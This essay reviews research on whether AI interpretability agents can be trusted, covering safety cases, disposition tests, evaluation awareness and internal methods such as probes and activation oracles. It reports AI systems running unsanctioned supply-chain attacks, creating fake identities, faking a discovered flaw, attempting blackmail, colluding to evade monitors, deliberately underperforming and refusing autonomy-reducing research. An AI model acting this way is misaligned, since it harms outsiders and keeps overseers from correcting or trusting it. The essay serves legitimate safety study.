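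An agent that withholds effort may leave no evidence of it, because a mediocre result could also come from an agent doing its best or from a problem that nobody could solve. If the work can be scored reliably, developers can train the agent to score higher, or compare its score with those of people and other models. In Anthropic's study, the agents beat the human ideas used for comparison, but this doesn't show that they did as well as they could. Comparing the five agents with one another would reveal even less, since they were copies of one model and might all hold back in the same way.

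Scheming makes each of these problems worse. Carlsmith compares checking a scheming AI's work to reviewing an employee's. A review that catches ordinary mistakes, or an employee's attempts to look good, may fail against someone who wants the company to collapse and has studied how the reviews work. Scientists have a good record of correcting errors in fields such as physics and biology, but they have rarely had to do so despite large amounts of deliberate sabotage.

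People can use an untrusted agent's report of a problem more safely than its report that it found none. If the agent reports that a certain feature makes a model deceive users, they can test the claim by turning the feature up and down. A false alarm wastes some of their time. If the agent reports that it found no such feature, they are relying on it to have looked hard and to have mentioned everything it saw. They can repeat the search, but then their confidence comes mostly from their own work.

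### From a lead to a hand-off

How much the agent's goals matter therefore depends on what people do with its work. The uses below are ordered from least to most trust required.

| Use | What people check | What depends on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A lead for human work | The whole idea, before they believe it | Which ideas they hear about |
| A repeatable result | The claim, by repeating the experiment | What it tested and left out |
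| A tool that others depend on | How the tool does on cases with known answers | How the tool does on all other cases |
| Hand-off | Nothing that makes a real difference | The quality and honesty of all the research |

The agent's goals hardly matter when researchers treat its finding as a lead to check for themselves. If the agent wrongly suggests that four neurons handle quotation marks, a researcher loses an afternoon checking it. The agent could steer researchers away from something by never suggesting it, but this does little harm if they have other sources of ideas.

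A result can also be safe to use if someone independent repeats it with their own data and code that they understand. The agent's goals then don't affect whether that claim is true. They matter only if people assume that the agent would have reported anything else worth knowing.

The agent's goals start to matter seriously when others depend on a tool it has built. Suppose a company runs the agent's deception detector on every new model. The company can test the detector on models it knows to be deceptive, but it wants to use it on models it knows nothing about. People can read the detector if it is a page of ordinary code, but not if it is another neural network, and a flaw that affects one case in 1,000 has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of not appearing in 100 random tests. An honest agent could introduce such a flaw by accident, but a dishonest one could put it exactly where nobody would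 test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that if agents design the measures of safety, any flaw in a measure will carry over into all the later research that tries to improve it.

Even a set of correct results can mislead. Suppose people consider a new model equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each of ten studies doubles the odds that it is safe. If the studies are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. If all ten rest on the same untested assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one study, leaving the odds at 2 to 1, or about 67%. An agent that chooses which studies to run could create this false confidence on purpose, or without noticing even if it is honest.

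Hand-off means letting AI systems do safety research with no meaningful human check on its quality. People could drift into it if the work looks fine at first and they stop checking closely. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* suggests that the line might be drawn just before hand-off. It also proposes giving safety researchers flawed AI work without warning them, to see whether they notice the flaws. If they miss simple flaws, they will probably miss subtle ones. Its author now thinks the experiment mostly wouldn't work as designed, so it is still unclear how good a safeguard human review would be. After hand-off, people no longer have that safeguard and can rely on the research only because of what they know about the agent's abilities and goals.

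## What evidence about its goals would be enough, and how much can behaviour supply?

People who can't check an agent's research need to know how it behaves when nobody checks, but they don't need a full account of its goals. An agent with strange goals might do honest research for as long as anyone used it, and its users would lose nothing. Its goals matter only because people can watch it in just a few of the situations that matter, and knowing its goals helps them predict what it will do in the rest.

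### Four things to show

An interpretability agent would need four dispositions before people could safely take its word.

1. **It reports unwelcome findings**, including those that count against its own aims or would delay a product its developers want to release.
2. **It treats models like itself no more gently than others.**
3. **It stays within its task** and leaves alone any weights, logs and computers that the study doesn't require.
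4. **It does all of this when it believes that nobody is checking.**

The first two dispositions mainly concern omissions, which people find hardest to catch by examining the research itself. An agent will often have to study earlier or later versions of the model it runs on, and it could treat them leniently without any plan to deceive, as GPT-5.6 Sol may have done when it analysed the Hugging Face attack. Staying within the task matters because the agent's work gives it access to other models' weights. The fourth disposition is the hardest to show, because an agent that recognises a test no longer believes that nobody is checking.

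A researcher who treats the agent's findings only as leads needs little evidence on any of these four points, while one who hands the research over to the agent needs strong evidence on all of them. In each case, a failure counts against the agent's disposition only if the agent could have done better. For example, an agent that reports everything it finds may still miss a hidden goal because its tools are too crude.

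### Where this evidence fits in a safety case

Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power organise evidence of this kind into a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument starts with a list of unacceptable outcomes. For an interpretability agent, one such outcome might be that a company releases a model with a hidden goal because the agent found the goal but left it out of its report.

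*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer might argue that an AI is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by scheming. As in the calculation of the risk of escape, the risk is the product of three probabilities: that the AI can scheme, that it will if it can, and that its scheming then leads to an unacceptable outcome.

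A developer can try to show that the AI can't scheme, that it couldn't cause harm even if it schemed, or that controls would stop it. Evidence of good dispositions lowers the estimated chance that the AI would scheme if it could. Balesni and colleagues allow such evidence only as extra support, because in 2024 there was little agreement on how to build a strong argument from it, or on whether that was possible.

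They illustrate this with an imagined agent that prepares training data at an AI company. The agent does well on tests of its ability to scheme, so the first argument fails. When testers tell it to doctor the data so that payments go to its own account, it succeeds about half the time, so the second argument fails too. The remaining argument relies on controls, but a weaker model that monitors the agent misses subtle attacks. A copy of the agent's own model is a better monitor, but the testers get the two copies to collude through patterns in code comments.

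The case for trusting an interpretability agent would be weaker. Balesni and colleagues list sabotage of safety research as a threat, and misleading people about a model takes roughly the same skills as studying it honestly, so any agent good enough for the job could do the harm. The main control is that people check the agent's work, and hand-off removes that check. Other AI systems could still check the work, but people would then need the same evidence about those systems. After hand-off, the case would rest almost entirely on the agent's dispositions, which Balesni and colleagues thought too weak a basis.

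In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company said it was still working towards full safety cases. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, under the guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further work. They should also hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade people who monitor that reasoning.

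Those guidelines cover only training, so they wouldn't apply to a finished agent doing research inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) goes further and describes a safety review before each new stage, including use by OpenAI's own staff. The company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. But it says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on isolating its models while it develops them. Its view of how far to rely on such evidence is close to that of Balesni and colleagues two years earlier.

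### Asking the agent what it would do

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) sorts safety assessments by whether they concern capability or propensity and whether they examine a system's internals or its behaviour. For an interpretability agent, the four kinds of assessment would address questions like these.

| | Internals | Behaviour |
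|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Do its activations show that it knows how to disguise a false result? | Can it disguise a false result when someone tells it to? |
| **Propensity** | Do its activations show that it means to mislead? | Does it mislead people when nobody has told it to? |

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the bottom right cell because they think people don't yet understand models' internals well enough to assess safety from them. How far that is still true depends on how well internal methods now work.

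The easiest way to study behaviour is to describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. A tester could ask, "Would you report a hidden goal in a model from your own family?" Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answer is weak evidence of what an agent would do. Their example is a model that learns it is about to be replaced. In a questionnaire, the model reads a few sentences that explain the situation and mention that it could secretly copy itself, and is then asked whether it would. An agent working in an office would instead receive a stream of chat about lunch, a fire safety policy, a list of files and a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade. Nobody would point out the opportunity to copy itself or offer a choice between two answers.

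A questionnaire therefore works only if two assumptions hold. The model's answers must match how it behaves once software gives it tools, memory and a stream of information, and its behaviour in one real situation must carry over to others. Unlike a model answering a questionnaire, which usually replies only once, an agent acts many times and sees the results. Even a sincere answer is reliable only if the model can predict its own behaviour accurately. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary and that the first assumption might be true. Still, a good answer is weak evidence in this case, because an honest agent and a scheming one would both promise to report the hidden goal.

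### Scoring a disposition

A more careful approach infers a disposition from many small choices. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard model for scoring ability tests:

P(success) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here θ is the test taker's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success.

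More ability never hurts in this model, but a system can have too much of a disposition as well as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a lower limit *b*ₗ and an upper limit *b*ᵤ:

P(success) = *A* × σ(*a*′(θ − *b*ₗ)) × σ(*a*′(*b*ᵤ − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the disposition. If *r* is half the distance between the limits, then *a*′ = *a* + e^(1/*r*) − 1, which makes the curve steeper when the acceptable band is narrow. The factor *A* = 1 ÷ σ(*a*′*r*)² makes success certain in the middle of the band. If the upper limit is infinite, the formula reduces to the one for ability.

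One question offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. Their average values are $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. On a scale of risk aversion, the question's limits are −3 and 1. With *a* set to 1, *r* is 2, *a*′ is about 1.65 and *A* is about 1.08. A system at −1 always chooses correctly, one at 1 does so about 54% of the time, and a very cautious one at 3 does so about 4% of the time, because it prefers the certain $10. After many such questions, researchers estimate a system's position on the scale, θ, by finding the value that makes its whole pattern of answers most probable.

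Romero-Alvarado and colleagues kept the questions easy, so that a wrong answer would reflect a disposition rather than a lack of ability. They prompted models towards one extreme or the other and measured how far each moved. These estimates predicted behaviour on other tasks, and combining them with measures of capability gave better predictions than either alone.

An interpretability agent can also be too reluctant to report hidden goals and miss real ones, or be too eager and raise so many false alarms that people ignore them. An over-eager agent would get full marks on a test made up only of models with hidden goals.

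Ready-made scales now exist for many dispositions, but not for the ones that matter for an interpretability agent. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), released in October, provides 28 scales, including need for power, conscientiousness and Machiavellianism. The closest to research honesty is probably "ultracrepidarianism", the tendency to give opinions on things one doesn't know about. No scale covers leniency towards similar models.

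GPT-4o wrote the battery's 8,376 questions, each for a particular band, and GPT-5.1 then estimated the bands without seeing the intended ones. Its estimates matched both intended limits exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level on both for 83.2%, though within one level is a rather loose standard on a seven-level scale. Romero and colleagues haven't yet used the battery to measure any AI system. The questions are also multiple-choice descriptions of situations, so the objection to questionnaires applies to them too.

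### What a rate of misconduct reveals

Researchers can avoid that objection by putting an agent in a situation and watching what it does. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether it would attack outsiders during a hacking exercise, for instance by slipping malicious code into a public software project that the target used. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, gave models a difficult exercise and a list of the networks they were allowed to attack. In most scenarios, the model read a summary of past work in which every earlier attempt had failed. Internet access also seemed to have been left on by accident, but other language models, mainly Claude Opus 5, simulated all the computers and people the model dealt with.

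Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, though nothing in the instructions suggested it. The older GPT-5.5 never did, though it faced fewer scenarios. GPT-6 Astra also created false identities and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

The result is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra tended to go beyond its task in at least some circumstances. It doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because AISI's scenario writer had guidance on which situations were likely to draw out the behaviour, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block it.

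Skill may also explain part of the difference between the two models. Many runs ended because the model couldn't get past a simulated CAPTCHA or obtain an email account before its budget ran out. GPT-6 Astra is a much better hacker than GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a later AISI test on a well-defended simulated network, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A model that tries to attack outsiders and fails can have the same disposition as one that succeeds. A fairer comparison would count the first deliberate step beyond the permitted targets, or use attacks so easy that both models could complete them.

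The tendency also depended heavily on the instructions. In the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behaviour in early testing, GPT-6 Astra acted against outsiders in 26 of 50 runs. AISI then added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", and the number fell to 4 of 49. Most of the attacks therefore seem to have depended on ambiguity about what was allowed, which one wouldn't expect if the model had a fixed aim of attacking outsiders. Ambiguity is a weaker excuse for the four runs in which it attacked despite the added sentence.

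Souly and colleagues could read the model's step-by-step reasoning, which doesn't point to a single motive. GPT-6 Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs in those ten scenarios, while the two older models never asked. An agent with a secret plan would have little reason to ask. But the only reply it got was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that no human was there. It also sometimes attacked targets it had concluded were out of bounds, reasoning that the attack was harmless or that no other route was left.

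An agent might do all this because it is too eager to finish, misreads its instructions, thinks nothing around it is real, or has a hidden aim that the attack would serve. The 29.2% is consistent with all of these explanations. They have different consequences for interpretability, since clearer instructions could largely fix a misreading but would do little about a hidden aim. AISI itself needed a separate inquiry after agents in one of its routine tests acted against real people and organisations. In October 2026, AISI published its examination of why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack.

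A high rate of one kind of misconduct also doesn't imply a high rate of another. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data much less often than Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. If all these results are right, Astra might be the more honest researcher even though it looked worse in AISI's test. Someone choosing a model for interpretability would need to know about each kind of conduct separately, because an average of the two wouldn't help much.

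### When the agent suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave worse or better than usual. Souly and colleagues think this evaluation awareness may have caused some of GPT-6 Astra's misconduct, since the model could have believed that the company it was attacking was imaginary and that no one would be harmed. But in some runs its reasoning described the people it was deceiving as real. Unusually good behaviour is more worrying in an interpretability agent, because a schemer would behave especially well whenever it suspected a test.

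AISI measured evaluation awareness in an earlier study that comes close to testing an interpretability agent. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had models act as research assistants in an AI company and do tasks such as choosing a monitor for another model or writing its training data. They varied the purpose of the research, the activity, whether the model under study was the assistant itself, and whether the assistant worked alone. They found no sabotage by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

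The last two models often refused openly, for example when the research would reduce models' autonomy. An interpretability agent that refused to study such topics would leave gaps in what people know.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. The figures for the early Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. These are minimum estimates, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so AISI also showed models pairs of transcripts and asked which came from a test. When both transcripts involved ordinary programming tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But all the models found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real use. This suggests that the simulated office was fairly convincing and that the tasks made the scenarios look like tests.

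Those models date from 2025, and newer agents may be better at recognising tests and less likely to mention them. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sealed-off environments had identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it. Futurum Group reports that GPT-6 Astra writes shorter, more compressed reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that in adversarial tests it could deliberately underperform without alerting monitors built to catch this. When a model writes down less of its reasoning, its failure to mention a test is weaker evidence that it didn't recognise the test.

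Better disguises wouldn't solve the whole problem. Balesni and colleagues point out that a schemer might believe an opportunity is real and still decide it isn't worth the risk of getting caught. It might be waiting for a better one, such as a message from another AI that is ready to cooperate. Or it might act on good opportunities only rarely, say one time in 10,000, so short tests would probably miss it.

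### What 300 clean runs can rule out

Suppose an agent misbehaves with the same probability *p* on every run, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* runs without misbehaving is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Researchers can rule out a given rate at 95% confidence if that chance is below 5%, so the highest rate they can't rule out is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

| Clean runs | Highest rate of misconduct not ruled out |
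|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

Three hundred clean runs rule out only rates of misbehaviour above about 1%. An agent that misreports one finding in 200 has a 22% chance of passing them all (0.995³⁰⁰), and would then misreport about 50 of its next 10,000 findings. Balesni and colleagues' schemer, which acts one time in 10,000, has a 97% chance of passing and would act about ten times in 100,000 runs of real work.

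Real tests usually establish less than the table suggests. If the 300 runs consist of 60 scenarios repeated five times, and the agent nearly always does the same thing in the same scenario, they provide only about as much evidence as 60 independent runs, and the limit rises to about 5%. If the grader detects only half of all misconduct, 300 apparently clean runs are still consistent with a misconduct rate of 2%.

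The formula also holds only if test runs resemble real ones. Some dispositions have rare triggers. For example, an agent that cheats only when it finds a way to alter its own logs will pass every test in which it can't reach them. AISI based its supply-chain test on things models had already done, and says nobody yet has a good way to find new kinds of failure.

Running more tests can't make up for an agent's ability to recognise them. Suppose an honest agent would always pass, and researchers initially think there is a 2% chance that training has left their agent with a hidden goal. If an agent with such a goal would fail the tests 90% of the time, a pass lowers that probability to about 0.2%. If it would fail half the time, a pass lowers the probability to about 1%. If it would recognise every test and behave well, the probability stays at 2% however many tests the researchers run.

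Researchers need to know how likely their tests are to expose a dishonest agent, and they can't learn this from a record of clean results. In AISI's sabotage study, an automated grader flagged some transcripts, but every flagged transcript that people reviewed was a false alarm. With no confirmed sabotage to learn from, the team found it hard to tune the grader. Researchers can estimate how often their tests catch dishonest agents by running them on agents deliberately trained or instructed to do dishonest research. The estimate is rough, because these agents may be easier to catch than one that became dishonest during training without anyone knowing.

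### A test suite for an interpretability agent

No published test covers all four dispositions, but researchers could build one from existing parts. The agent would study models with known flaws while the researchers changed one circumstance at a time.

| Disposition | What the researchers change | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reports unwelcome findings | Whether reporting the flaw would delay a release or lead to the agent's replacement | It reports the flaw less often when reporting has a cost |
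| Treats similar models equally | Whether the label says that the model belongs to the agent's own family | The same model gets a kinder report under a family label |
| Stays within its task | Whether the scorer, the logs and other models' weights are within reach | It opens or alters them |
| Behaves the same when unchecked | Whether the agent has reason to expect a review | Its work gets worse, or its reports more favourable, without one |

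The flaws should include some that the agent might have a reason to overlook. For example, the agent could be asked to examine a model from its own family that was trained to have a known hidden goal, a monitor that fails to notice misconduct by the agent's own model, or a possible successor that cheats on tests in the same way as the agent does.

The researchers would first ask a separate copy of the agent, which shares no memory with the copy tested later, to find each flaw. If it can't find a flaw when told to look for one, the agent's failure to report that flaw in the later test is not evidence about its honesty. They would also include models without flaws, to catch an agent that reports a hidden goal in every model.

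Swapping the labels matters because an agent may know its own family of models better. If it reports fewer flaws in the same model when that model is labelled as family, skill can't explain the difference. A large bias of this sort takes fairly few trials to detect. Suppose the agent reports 90% of flaws in models labelled as another company's and 75% in models labelled as family. About 100 independent trials under each label would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the second figure were 88%, the researchers would need about 3,800 trials under each label. So the suite could catch a habit of leniency quite easily, but it would probably miss an agent that lied about one important model and was honest about all the rest.

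AISI's method of simulating everything with a language model would probably not work here. Its simulator made mistakes even with CAPTCHAs and file fingerprints, and simulated activations would be much harder to keep consistent. An interpretability agent would also be unusually good at noticing the inconsistencies. So the suite would have to use real models and real experiments, some lasting days, and running thousands of trials would be expensive.

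Interpretability agents should be easier to test than most others in one respect, because their ordinary work of looking for hidden goals in other models already resembles a test. The sabotage study notes that a test-like task is less of a problem if the real work looks the same. If researchers mixed planted cases into the agent's queue and handled every report the same way, it would have about as much reason to suspect a test during real work as during a test. A cautious schemer might then behave well all the time, which would be a success for as long as the mixing continued and the agent couldn't tell the cases apart.

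An agent that is good at interpretability may be able to look inside a target model and tell whether a goal was planted or developed by accident. A goal planted with a short burst of extra training could leave different traces from an accidental one, and the agent might learn to report only the planted kind. To reduce this risk, researchers could also test the agent on models whose faults nobody planted, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back. An agent running on a later OpenAI model could study it without being told about the problem. Unless someone had already worked out the cause, people couldn't grade the agent's explanation of the fault, but they could check whether it reported one.

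## What can be learned by looking inside the agent?

Two interpretability agents can pass the same tests for different reasons. One might report every hidden goal it finds because it aims to inform people, and the other because it expects someone to check. If they would act differently when nobody was checking, their networks must differ somewhere, though the difference may not be active during the tests. Researchers therefore want internal evidence from a system's activations, weights or circuits.

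Developers also want to look inside an agent after something has gone wrong. Suppose an agent's report omits a feature that makes a model lie. The agent may have hidden the feature, thought it unimportant, or lost track of it over a run of several days. Google DeepMind's interpretability team calls the work of telling such cases apart the "science of misalignment". Its example is a model that puts a security flaw into important monitoring code. If the model was scheming, its developers should raise the alarm and look for the same problem elsewhere. If it was confused, they should fix the mistake without treating it as an attack. The cause is hardest to find when a model misbehaves rarely and avoids detection.

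### Written reasoning

The easiest place to look is the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they act. It is text, so it counts as behavioural evidence, but it often contains steps that the final answer leaves out. In a chain of thought, a "goal" is an intention that the model writes down. Google DeepMind's team considers this evidence imperfect but surprisingly faithful, especially on the most complex tasks, where a model probably needs the written steps to reach an answer.

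The team also warns that developers could easily lose the ability to learn from a model's written reasoning. If training rewards or penalises what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning and act as before. Future models may also reason in lists of numbers instead of words, which people would be unable to read. Written reasoning already provides less evidence than it did, as GPT-6 Astra's compressed reasoning shows.

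Models also act for reasons that they don't write down. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found many behaviours in reasoning models whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning. Asking a model to explain itself afterwards may not help much either. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own behaviour and, separately, each other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did after the same training, so there was no sign that either had access to its own internals that an outsider lacked.

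### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that people train on a model's activations. To build one for deception, they collect examples in which a model lies and examples in which it tells the truth, and record the activations in each. If *h* is the list of activations at some layer, the simplest probe computes

P(deceptive) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula for dispositions. Training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best separate the two groups. Because the model has to compute *h* anyway, running a probe takes almost no extra compute. Google DeepMind's team suggests using probes as a first layer of monitoring, then checking whatever they flag with slower methods that use more resources.

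The team says probes already detect misuse of frontier models well. Work on deception is at an earlier stage. So far it has produced a proof of concept and a first set of evaluations, and the team has found significant conceptual problems with simple approaches.

Rare misconduct is difficult for any probe because false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose an agent misleads people in one report out of 1,000, and a probe catches 90% of misleading reports but also flags 1% of honest ones. In 100,000 reports, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. The probe could still be very useful, because people would investigate about 1,100 reports instead of 100,000.

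A probe measures how closely an agent's activations resemble examples that people have labelled, not what the agent wants. Someone must therefore have already thought of the category and found true cases of it. Barez and colleagues also caution researchers to consider what they can legitimately conclude from the presence of information in a network. This matters a great deal for an interpretability agent, which may work entirely on deception. An honest agent has to represent deception to write "this feature makes the model lie", and a crude probe might wrongly flag it as deceptive. A better probe would need training examples of honest and dishonest reports about the same deceptive models.

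### Audits of models with planted goals

Researchers often don't know in advance what goal to look for. To test whether their methods can find one anyway, they use planted-goal models, which they train to have a known hidden goal. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the scoring system used in its training. The model had learned that this system gave higher scores to responses with odd features, such as chocolate in recipes and advice to drink bottled water. It included these features while concealing its goal from users. Three of four teams of human investigators discovered the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

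Sheshadri and colleagues wanted a test that they could repeat without human teams. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

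The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target's internals. With this tool, another model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text, outside the chat format in which it had learned to keep its secret.

Tools that read or altered activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and with the weaker method against confessing. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered success by almost four percentage points. Steering models towards honesty had the lowest overall success rate, 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

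One hidden behaviour was a bias against AI regulation. In one version of the model, conversation exposed this bias in 1 of 16 runs, sparse autoencoders in 8, and a tool that describes activations in words in 14, but two tools that did not use the model's internals reached 15. In another case, a sparse autoencoder showed features about the formats used in programming competitions, which pointed towards the faked solutions. The agent missed the connection and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might do better, so some of these failures may come from the agent rather than the tools.

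In these audits, a "goal" is whatever behaviour the trainers wrote down. Some of the 14 behaviours are barely goals, such as becoming increasingly peppy during a conversation. An investigator who correctly reports that a model flatters people has found a disposition, but hasn't shown that the model flatters them to achieve something.

### Models that describe activations

The tool that reached 14 of 16 was an activation oracle, a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, reported that these oracles matched or beat the best interpretability methods at auditing. One model they tested was trained to give clues to a secret word without saying it. A successful strategy was to ask the oracle which concepts were active just before the model began its answer and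 pick out any that had not appeared in the conversation.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both models receive a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. This checks the descriptions without human labels, but a good reconstruction shows only that the description carries information about the activation. Some sentences in the description may still be false.

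Activation oracles can also give invented answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) includes tests for answers that are obviously invented, given the text the activations came from. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B whose confidence figure was, on average, higher when its answer was wrong than when it was right. A confidence measure based on the probabilities the oracle gave to five fixed labels was more useful.

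These tools express a "goal" as a sentence, such as "the model wants to please whoever is grading it", which someone then has to confirm. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested how much such descriptions help to explain behaviour that nobody had planted in the models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B read a short piece of code containing a function with inputs named "max" and "min", and gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 attempts. When an investigating agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently misled it.

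The researchers collected 1,294 claims of this sort about Gemma, each stating that a particular change to the prompt would substantially change a particular behaviour. They already knew which claims were true because they had made the changes. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to judge each claim from the transcript, either alone or with help from an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that Claude rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one.

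None of the tools helped. Across all settings tested, the difference in AUROC lay between −0.012 and +0.004, and was never statistically distinguishable from zero. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the tools, and a night of automated attempts to improve the instructions didn't help either. The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims where the change did affect the behaviour.

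Some people defend these tools as a source of ideas that other methods can test. Karvonen and colleagues checked this with four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, the correct cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

The experiment tested explanations of ordinary behaviour rather than the detection of hidden goals, and the tools could only read activations, not change them. Its questions were also easier to answer by editing the prompt, and a full investigation done that way cost only one or two dollars. When people can recreate the situation, prompt editing is often the better way to tell confusion from intent, as when AISI clarified which targets GPT-6 Astra could attack. But it can't settle every question, such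 as whether an agent silently recognised a test. The tools' failure on easier questions is a reason to trust them less on questions like that.

### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read activations by asking which words they make a model more likely to write, either immediately or later. They compute, for each layer ℓ,

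*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ ÷ ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*

Here *h*_ℓ,*t* is the list of activations at layer ℓ and position *t* in a text, and *h*_final,*t*′ is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first list alters the second. Averaging over 1,000 texts gives an activation's general effect rather than its effect in one passage. Multiplying a new activation by *J*_ℓ and applying the model's usual final step for choosing words gives a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens.

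One test of the method used an audit in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a flaw in an operating system's code. The model found none, so it inserted a fake flaw and prepared to present it as a discovery. When it changed course, the method's list of words included "panic". As it wrote the word "add", the list included "fake", although nothing in the model's text had yet mentioned deception. An interpretability agent that invented a finding would be doing much the same thing. The word "fake" is evidence against confusion, since a model that believed in its discovery would have little reason to represent it that way. The word doesn't show whether the model had a longer plan or was only desperate to finish the task.

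Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on the activations they read. They placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional office where it learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lists early on. In 71% of runs, the model said in its reasoning that the situation was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions in its activations for about two dozen such words, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

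This could make behavioural tests more informative, because researchers could repeat them with the model's recognition of the test suppressed. The 7% isn't an estimate of how often the model would blackmail people in a real office, since the intervention changed the model. In most runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds. An agent might recognise a test in ways that the removed directions don't capture, or notice the intervention. In another of the experiments, the researchers inserted a concept into a model's activations, and the model reported it 54% of the time.

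With this method, a goal would show up as words that keep appearing even when they are unrelated to the conversation. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to seek high ratings from its scorer. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 as the model began to answer, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a comparison model without the planted goal. However, the researchers knew which words to count because they already knew the goal. Someone auditing an unfamiliar agent would have to notice such words among many ordinary ones and guess what they meant.

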